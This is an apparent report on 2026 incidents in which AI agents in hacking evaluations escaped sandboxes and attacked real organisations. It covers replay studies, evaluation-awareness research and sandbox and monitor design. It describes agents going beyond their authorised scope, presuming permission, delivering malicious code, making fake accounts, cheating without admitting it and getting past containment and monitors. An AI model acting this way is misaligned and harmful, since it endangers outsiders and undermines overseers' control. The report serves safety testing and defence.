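Mythos 5 acted much the same when given hints that the internet was real, although it mentioned that possibility far more often. Researchers added realistic details, such as genuine certificate information, to the tool output when the model was about to commit to the upload. The share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as without the hints. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

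An unambiguous statement worked much better. When the researchers added a line to the tool output saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's beliefs about whether its surroundings were real therefore affected its behaviour, but strong evidence short of certainty wasn't enough.

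The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems and accounts named in its task were in scope. It never stopped without a reminder. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. This complicates its suggestion in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If a reminder loses much of its effect after three turns, an instruction at the start of a run with almost 1,900 actions might have little effect by the end. But an early instruction could also prevent the agent from starting on the harmful plan, leaving no momentum to overcome. The replays can't test this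 because they begin near the harmful action.

### A model that could have quit

The internal research model gave more thought to whether its surroundings were real. After its target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) considering whether the internet was real, and ran tests to find out. Some results seemed odd. For example, a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast.

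Even so, the model misjudged the evidence. During the run, it judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy put the figure at 66%. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. It was more willing than Mythos 5 to admit its bias, and when researchers asked about it, every answer conceded it at least partly.

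Its stated belief was also more strongly connected to its behaviour. In the original run, the model stopped after recognising a real company's name. It did this in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. The model always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated.

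The model's behavior changed a lot when researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. It always gave up within four turns if it had just found that its target was gone, but if it had already started deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

The pressure to finish may therefore have helped produce the false belief. In another experiment, researchers gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for a simulated target instead of abandoning the task. An agent that keeps searching has many opportunities to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

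### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether its target company existed, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. The explanation it gave as most likely was that the organisers of the exercise had an arrangement with a real company.

The model had almost no basis for assuming it had permission, since nobody had told it about any arrangement. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. But when researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none.

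Believing that a target is real is different from believing that it is off limits. Professional testers attack real systems with the owners' permission, and a simulated machine can be off limits if it runs the scoring or belongs to another contestant. The internal research model assumed that the machines near its target were meant for other competitors and concluded that they were therefore in scope. That conclusion seems doubtful even for simulated machines.

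To see which belief mattered for Opus 4.7, the researchers edited the transcript at the point where it was about to engage the real company:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total that engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
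| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The domain record made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already thought the company was real. The banner cut engagement by about two-thirds and nearly eliminated the more aggressive actions. The agent found both the record and the banner in its tool outputs, so they can be compared fairly well, although the banner was much more explicit. The operator's note had added weight because it came from the person in charge.

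AISI's replays of the GitHub attack gave a similar result. Information about the maintainer did not stop Mythos 5, while an explicit prohibition usually did.

The early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in about 1% and never asked whether it had permission. When researchers questioned it, it always said that the exercise authorised its actions. Two of the four models therefore attacked without relying on the idea that the internet was fake.

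### Where the habit may come from

Training may teach models to expect simulations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, mostly in artificial environments, and receives rewards for success. Anthropic suggests that models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and said that this was acceptable because the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved websites where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

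This resembles the incidents but doesn't establish their cause. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it consistently. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Anthropic does think it made one mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra, impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, it trained a version with a wider range of such tasks and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

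Newer models also held back more often in some replays. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back when replayed from the point in the research model's transcript where the attacks on neighbouring machines began. These replays cover only a single turn after another model's actions, so they don't show how the newer models would behave over a whole run.

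### Can models recognise a test?

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better in tests than in real use, which makes the results look too good. In the incidents, models wrongly thought they were in a test and behaved worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recognise in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

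Twelve models tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, taken from a collection of 746. AUROC, the measure used, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than that company's other models.

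A model can rank transcripts well and still label too many of them as tests. In a smaller experiment within the study, six models judged coding conversations from real use, and about half of their answers classified the conversations as tests. That experiment used only two questions, and the models read finished transcripts instead of doing the work themselves. Still, the result suggests that models also mistake real work for a test outside hacking exercises.

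Li and colleagues also distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to think about the question unprompted. Developers often estimate that tendency by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. Such counts can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models:

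| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test spontaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

If testers had looked only at spontaneous mentions, they would have concluded that the newer model was less aware that its surroundings were simulated. But asking a model can prompt it to consider the possibility, so the higher figure doesn't show what Opus 4.6 had noticed during the task.

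Donnelly and colleagues tested whether researchers can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They applied three families of detection methods that had no information about the symbol, and none consistently beat chance. This failure is another reason for caution about inferring beliefs from a model's internals, although Anthropic used different tools on Mythos 5. The trained model also produced the symbol mainly for exam-style questions and hardly ever in tests of agents, so the experiment may not apply well to long hacking tasks.

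It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review studies in which safety-related behaviour shifted when researchers increased or suppressed this awareness, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Another study found small effects at most when researchers added or removed statements about being in a test. The incidents don't settle the question, because the agents had also received false information and, in some cases, impossible tasks.

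Hiding every sign of a test is probably not feasible. In AISI's OpenClaw experiment, the agent also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from how it had been deployed and what it knew about the institute's work. Removing identifying details might not have prevented this, since an unusually empty environment also suggests a test. AISI worries that an agent that recognises a test could sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

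### Does "it thought it was a game" excuse the attack?

An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a person for an action that would otherwise be wrong. A security professional who attacks the wrong server because the client supplied the wrong address deserves less blame than one who never checked the address. Anthropic's agents have part of this excuse, because their prompts contained a false statement and no list of permitted targets.

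Mythos 5 was falsely told it was offline, but this excuse gets weaker as the run goes on. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while it was looking for money to pay for a phone number. A false statement about being offline also cannot explain its behaviour in AISI's test, where, as Anthropic notes, it had internet access by design.

Even if an agent sincerely believes its target is probably fake, that does little to justify continuing. Researchers once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it estimated 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. If an agent continues and the target is real, a stranger may lose a database, which is much worse than a tester losing one run because the agent stopped unnecessarily. A 5% chance that the target is real is therefore a good reason to stop and ask,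 and an agent that repeatedly continues at such odds will eventually harm someone.

Agents should attack only what they have been authorised to attack, whether or not it is real. This rule works in both ordinary work and hacking tests. Training agents to treat every environment as real would help in ordinary work, but it wouldn't settle how they should act in a hacking test, where attacking is the task. Testers can apply the permission rule without making their ranges less realistic, because a list of permitted targets doesn't reveal which of them are fake. The replays suggest that agents often obey such limits, but not reliably enough for a tester to depend on them.

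## How can a test be realistic without touching the real world?

Realism has several parts, and a tester can keep some of them and leave out others. Five matter most for agents:

- Tools: does the agent's shell, browser or email account work as it would in real use?
- Targets: do the systems it acts on run real software, with real weaknesses and defences?
- People: is there anyone for the agent to ask, persuade or deceive, and anyone who might stop it?
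- Time: does the run last as long as the real work would?
- Consequences: do the agent's actions have lasting effects, and does the agent treat those effects as if they matter?

A capability test measures what an agent can do. It needs working tools and targets, because whether an attack succeeds depends on how the target's software behaves. Whether the agent believes the environment is real matters less, as long as it performs as well as it can.

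A test of conduct measures what an agent chooses to do. The targets in such a test don't need real weaknesses, because testers can record an attempted attack whether or not it would have worked. But the agent has to take the consequences seriously, or its choices are poor evidence of how it would behave in real use.

AISI opened the internet connection in its July test to measure capability. The test's most important result was about conduct, which testers can study with far less contact with the outside world.

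### Tool outputs written by a language model

The safest option is to give the agent no working tools. When the agent requests a command, a second language model writes what the command might have returned. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace this approach to ToolEmu, a 2023 system in which an emulator based on GPT-4 generated tool outputs from written specifications. People sometimes call such a system a sandbox too, although it doesn't isolate anything, because none of the agent's commands run.

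When a second model simulates the environment, the tester can set up a bank, a hospital or an open-source project just by describing it. The second model can also play people, who are difficult to include in other kinds of test. But it also decides whether an attack works, so a plausible attack may succeed in the simulation even if it would fail on a real system. This makes the method poor for measuring hacking skill but useful for studying how an agent behaves.

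AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment before the model's public release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. The model had no real internet access, because the tests used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates the surroundings of the model under test. The auditor was usually Claude Opus 5.

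The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work. One summary covered about 18 hours and listed around 20 failed approaches, which gave Astra the history of a long and frustrating run without anyone having to carry it out.

They also tried to make the simulation more convincing. The auditor had made mistakes with details such as hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file), so they gave it simple tools for these. If Astra noticed an error, the auditor could go back and correct the output.

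Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Astra also created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Many runs ended while Astra was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA or find an email account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

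Ten of the 100 scenarios were those that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs of these ten, so leaving them out would lower the overall rate of 29% by only two or three percentage points. But the other 90 were also unusual for hacking tests, because the model that wrote the scenarios had received guidance on which situations tend to produce this behaviour. The rate in ordinary tests could therefore be much lower than 29%.

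### What happened when Astra asked for permission?

In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

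A human supervisor would presumably have refused many of these requests. The lack of a supervisor may therefore have affected the results as much as the lack of a real internet did. The automatic reply is standard in agent tests and realistic for an agent that runs unattended. For an agent that works with a person, testers could have the auditor play a supervisor who gives real answers.

The wording of the scope also made a large difference. The original instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which didn't include the public internet. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

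AISI's July prompt had a similar gap. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. A list of permitted targets apparently works much better if it also rules out everything else.

### Anthropic's rebuilt incidents

Anthropic also simulated parts of its own incidents and of the Hugging Face attack. Some tasks could not be completed without probing or breaking the sandbox. Another was a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

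These figures are hard to interpret, partly because the tests are built to bring out bad behaviour. An agent in Anthropic's task could get the flag only by breaking the rules, so an honest agent had to fail. An auditor model can add to the pressure, since Petri is designed to find risky behaviour and lets the auditor return to an earlier point and try something else. Souly and colleagues checked the messages Astra received and don't believe these messages encouraged the attacks, but a scenario can put pressure on an agent even if no single message does.

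The other reason is that a model in a simulation is right to call its surroundings fake. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. In the original incidents, models were wrong about this and put real organisations at risk, but nobody could get hurt in the simulation. A 30% rate of harmful actions might therefore mean that these models would often attack real people in the same situation, or that they correctly recognised that no people were involved. This is why Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

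However, recognising a simulation doesn't fully excuse an agent's behaviour. Souly and colleagues point out that Astra broke the rules of its exercise whether or not the targets were real. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it claimed a hash was fake because it had only 63 characters, when the hash had the correct 64.

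### The same test on eight models

AISI later ran its supply-chain scenarios on eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why the models held back when they did:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
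| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model that holds back only when an attack looks too difficult may attack once it becomes more capable or the target becomes easier. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

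The newest Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newest models may have behaved well because they had improved or because they recognised the test, and AISI can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

Astra's score could be wrong in the other direction. It wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more often than it would on the real internet. If the simulation makes one model look worse than it is and another look better, their ranking is also uncertain.

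Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time in Anthropic's rebuilt task but hardly ever delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios. The two tests used different tasks and counted different actions, and the large gap between their results suggests that no single rate is a property of the model. The ranking is more informative than the rates, because Mythos 5 was the worst model in both tests even though the scenarios differed.

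### Tests built from real work

Another way to make a test realistic is to use tasks that people have given to an agent. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In its safety overview, the company concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

This seems to contradict AISI's finding that Astra went out of scope far more often than Sol. But both results could be correct, because a model could be more careful in everyday work and more dangerous when it gets stuck. Most coding tasks are presumably possible and don't ask the agent to break into anything, whereas AISI chose hacking exercises in which everything tried had already failed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving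 the independent findings out of its launch announcement, though the system card (the technical document published with a model) did describe them.

Real tasks are good for estimating how often an agent misbehaves in normal use, which deliberately provocative scenarios can't show. They are less useful for studying rare situations, because even a large collection may contain few of the conditions that led to the incidents. Records of real work can also contain passwords and personal details, so a tester who uses them may put sensitive data back into an environment that was supposed to have none.

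A test based on a real transcript may not convince the agent either. When AISI replayed the GitHub attack from the July transcript, it left out Astra's results because the model was too aware of the simulation.

### Replicas of real services

A replica is working software that imitates a particular service. If an agent deletes a message in a replica of an email service, the message will still be missing when the agent looks again. If a language model invents the service's outputs instead, later outputs can contradict such changes.

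*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with more than 50 environments in 14 domains. They include imitations of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, with the same kinds of screens and tool connections as the real services. Testers can reset an environment to a chosen state and repeat an attack under the same conditions. *OpenAgentSafety* used local copies of websites in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

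Chen and colleagues criticise earlier tests such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm for using tools that returned fixed outputs, and they consider Petri's environments highly simplified. In their own platform, a program checks what has changed in the environment, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through.

This check matters because agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Someone who read only the refusal would think the agent had behaved safely.

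The platform mainly tests whether attackers can manipulate or misuse agents. More than 25% of attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most robust agent. When a third party hid instructions in the material an agent used, agents built with Google's toolkit were the most vulnerable, at 55.7%. When the user was the attacker, the highest rate was 59.6%, for OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers used another AI agent to search for attacks that worked, so these rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

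Replicas preserve tools and lasting effects, but they cover only what their designers chose to build. The environments in DTap support the core functions that agents commonly use, so an unusual action may not work. Replicas also take a lot of work to build. The DTap platform and its tasks took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months.

Replicas run on real machines, unlike invented tool outputs, so an agent may be able to break out of them. If the network is accidentally open, a familiar name could also lead the agent to the real service, much as one led Opus 4.7 to a real company.

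### Closed cyber ranges

A closed range runs real operating systems and programs but has no connection to the outside. It suits capability tests well because the agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in actual software.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The agents started without login details for the network and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

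Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI disabled internet access for all the runs.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the range left out. Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching, and the company had no real users. It also had no cloud services for managing logins, which most organisations rely on. AISI turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to take the result seriously, but said it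 doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The Zero Energy range also had a network error, a router setting that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the test easier than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct the error and test starting points both outside and inside the network. The main advantage of a closed range is that an error like this affects only the test result, whereas the network error in Anthropic's tests exposed real companies to attack.

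A closed range doesn't prevent cheating. UK AISI found that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. So testers still have to check how the agent reached the flag.

### A simulated internet

A closed range can include its own small internet, with copied websites, a local package index and invented people. An agent could then search for information, install software and even try a supply-chain attack without affecting outsiders.

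The imitation will always be incomplete, because testers can't copy the whole web or keep their copy up to date. An agent that can't find what it needs may look for a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI's agent did in September.

It is hard to predict whether an agent will believe that a simulated internet is real. In AISI's supply-chain scenarios, a language model wrote all of GitHub's responses. In one run, Mythos 5 concluded that it was using the real GitHub because it thought no cyber range could have produced such a convincing security certificate. In another excerpt, it concluded that GitHub and its certificates were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every model except Astra stated that the services were real more often than it stated that they were simulated.

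Two of the models in Anthropic's incidents had made the opposite mistake and thought the real internet was fake. Accurate details don't guarantee that an agent will take the consequences seriously, and a fairly rough imitation is sometimes enough to make it do so. In a test of conduct, it makes sense to read what the agent wrote about its surroundings in each run and check whether the results differed when it called them fake.

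### Filtered access

With filtered access, the agent can use selected parts of the real internet. For example, it might be able to install packages and read documentation but not visit other websites. This gives it current tools and information, which an offline copy may lack.

The filter can become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did. A permitted website may also let the agent do more than read. An agent that needs GitHub to download a tool could also create an account there and send code to a stranger, unless the filter blocks this. Testers can avoid both problems by downloading the tools in advance, though they may not be able to predict everything the agent will need.

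Filtered access also helps little when a test involves people. Letting the agent contact real people puts them at risk, and if the filter blocks that contact, the tester still has to simulate them.

### Does only live access show what a model can do?

AISI argues for open internet access by comparing the agent with a human attacker, who can look up an unfamiliar error, rent a server or find out who works at a company. An agent that can't do these things may perform worse.

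Zero Energy shows that testers can measure very advanced skills without live access. The two successful models had a machine with ordinary security software and built or repaired other tools themselves. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them.

The lack of internet access matters more when a model fails. An agent that breaks into a closed range has the skills to do so, apart from any help it got from errors in the test, but one that fails might have succeeded with a tool from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in Zero Energy therefore don't show that an attacker using Sol would fail against a similar network. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs to test it with tools from the internet available.

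Testers could measure how much the internet contributes by running the same agent on the same range with and without internet access. They would have to exclude runs in which the agent found a published solution. AISI's Zero Energy results can't provide this comparison because the internet was off throughout.

Live internet access doesn't supply most of what Zero Energy lacked, either. Many companies on the internet have real employees, cloud services and security teams, but they haven't agreed to let the agent attack them. AISI would have to simulate those defences or arrange a test with a willing organisation.

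A better argument for live access is that it can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, as it did in July. AISI acknowledges that testers also need to find failures that earlier models haven't shown, and calls this an urgent, unsolved problem (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

But simulations can also produce surprises, especially when a language model responds to whatever the agent tries. In a separate set of scenarios, Astra set up fake accounts to get free computing power and contacted simulated people for help. Souly and colleagues found that Astra behaved in more varied ways across their tests than in the July incident. If a closed test seems to be limiting an agent, testers can add the missing tool, website or person and run the test again.

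## How should a sandbox be designed when the agent itself is the hazard?

A threat model describes who might cause damage, what they might damage and how they could reach it. Testers used to design sandboxes mainly to protect their own systems and secrets from the agent. Since the incidents of 2026, sandboxes also have to protect outsiders, including people who don't know about the test.

Protecting the tester and protecting outsiders call for different measures. A tester can keep its secrets out of the sandbox and accept some risk to its own machines. It has no right to accept risks for outsiders, and it can't rely on their defences, but it can control everything that leaves the sandbox.

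AISI now says that testers should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. OpenAI assumes that parts of the containment will fail, so it designed its new research environment to hold even if an agent takes over a run, a supporting service or a whole machine. Both assumptions make sense even if the agent has no hostile intentions, because an agent stuck on an exercise can use the same routes as an intruder.

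Anthropic says hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward agents for getting around obstacles persistently and creatively, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

### How small risks add up

Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found six in which an agent broke into real organisations, which is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. Even a risk this small becomes substantial over many runs. If each run independently carries a risk p, the chance that n runs all finish without a break-in is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20,000 runs at the observed rate, this is about 43%, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 57%.

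This only illustrates the effect of scale and doesn't predict what will happen to another tester. Four of the six runs were repeats of one task and attacked the same company, so they weren't independent. If those four count as a single event, the chance of another event in 20,000 runs falls to about 35%. The rate also comes from runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, so it doesn't apply to a sealed sandbox. The count was also provisional, because Anthropic later found a seventh run among transcripts its first search had missed.

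Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards, which Anthropic says it generally did, is a weak safeguard. By the same arithmetic, a tester who read a random tenth of them would have had about a 47% chance of seeing any of the six runs, and would have seen them only after the damage.

### Closing the network and testing that it is closed

The most direct measure is to deny outbound access unless someone has justified it. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model's API, which software uses to exchange text with the model. The API keys stay outside the environment, where the agent can't find them.

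Blocking direct connections isn't enough, as OpenAI's package service showed. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk runs from having "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system that is connected. It also enforces the network rules in two places, around the sandbox and around the larger cluster of machines. An agent that takes over its own machine might change the rules there, but it would still face a separate firewall that it can't edit.

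The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a critic named Keirstead who would have removed the agents' access to the package service. In his design, an agent asks a person or another agent outside the sandbox for a package, and they put it in a read-only location. This would have prevented both the internet access and the message board, because agents can't leave notes where they can't write. The requests would still be messages to the outside, so whoever handles them would have to be careful about what they fetch.

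Keirstead also says that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction. This is hard to combine with a model that runs outside the sandbox, as models usually do, because commands have to go in and results have to come out. The tester would probably have to put the model inside the sealed area too.

Anthropic wants its partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should also examine the settings for weaknesses and then ask the model under test to try to escape, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. This escape test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

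Anthropic recommends testing a sandbox for escape routes at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If an agent finds a way out once in 5,000 attempts, a dozen practice attempts will almost certainly miss it. Even thorough testing may not be enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says agents escaped the company's sandbox by combining several unknown flaws, although the company had tested and validated it.

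### Separate credentials for each run

If each run has its own credential, a shared service can show an agent only the files that belong to its run. Staff can also trace an action to a run and cancel that run's access without disturbing other runs.

This works only if the service rejects requests without a credential, because otherwise it can't keep its users apart. According to OpenAI, after responders removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, agents rebuilt their message board using requests that required no login.

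### A task the agent can finish or leave

Anthropic now asks partners to state in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are in scope. It wants them to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, which would make the claim false.

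Anthropic's replays suggest that an agent's response to a scope reminder weakens as it keeps working. A written scope is therefore also useful to the monitor, which can keep applying it. Anthropic asks partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Without it, the monitor would have difficulty distinguishing authorised attacks from unauthorised ones in a hacking test.

The task should also be solvable within that scope. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable "in principle", while AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. AISI's standard is better, because a task that an agent could solve only by attacking a stranger would still be solvable in principle. A convincing check would be to run a known solution in the same environment, with the same permissions, before the agent starts.

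Broken tasks seem to be common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The 10% figure covers training environments of all kinds, so it may not apply to hacking tests.

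It isn't always possible to prove that a task can be solved. The most informative tests may include tasks that nobody has solved, and OpenAI acknowledges that some tasks in ExploitGym may have no known solution. A solvable task can also break during the run, as two of the tasks in Anthropic's incidents did. The agent needs a way to stop in both cases.

An abort command should end the run even when the target has disappeared, and using it for a good reason shouldn't reduce the agent's reward. The tester has to try the command beforehand, since the agent in Anthropic's January incident repeatedly tried to give up and couldn't. Anthropic's August practices for partners don't mention an abort command, although they appeared before the company disclosed that incident.

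An exit also helps only if the agent will use it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Some of its agents had already declined to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. One noted in its reasoning that other agents were gaining access to the company's servers and called this "clearly unethical".

### Watching a run with the power to stop it

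Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the failures at the three organisations were different but that all of them lacked monitoring. This is broadly right, although some monitoring did exist. AISI's general security system detected the traffic through Tor, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The organisations lacked a monitor that tracked the agents' actions during these tests and could stop them.

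OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. Rep. Casar's office made a similar criticism of Anthropic, writing in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught its incidents.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that examines an agent's actions before they run. If the agent aggressively probes the sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring that reviews transcripts offline can miss such cases.

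A harmful attack is hard to recognise in a test that consists of attacks. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. But they would have done so by stopping each test within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

Anthropic also tried the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which lets its coding agent work with less supervision. This classifier judges each proposed action and denies the dangerous ones. The agent learns why and can try something else. Applied to the recorded incidents, it would have blocked very different shares of the agents' actions:

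| Model in the incident | Actions blocked | What the model tended to do after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions, which the classifier often blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company but continued exploring |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have reliably prevented harm in the third. The company suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Evidence about what happened after a block comes from a limited number of replays.

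These percentages are shares of actions, not chances of stopping an attack. With 66% of its actions blocked, Mythos 5 could still have carried out the other third. A monitor that ends the run at the first warning can work with a much lower rate. If it caught 7% of harmful actions at random, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of 50. In reality the warnings would probably cluster, which would lower that chance, and the agent might delete something before the first one. Such a monitor would also end many legitimate runs if it raised false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in cyber tests because it flags too much.

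Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. But Anthropic built the monitor after seeing those incidents, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would recognise a new kind of escape.

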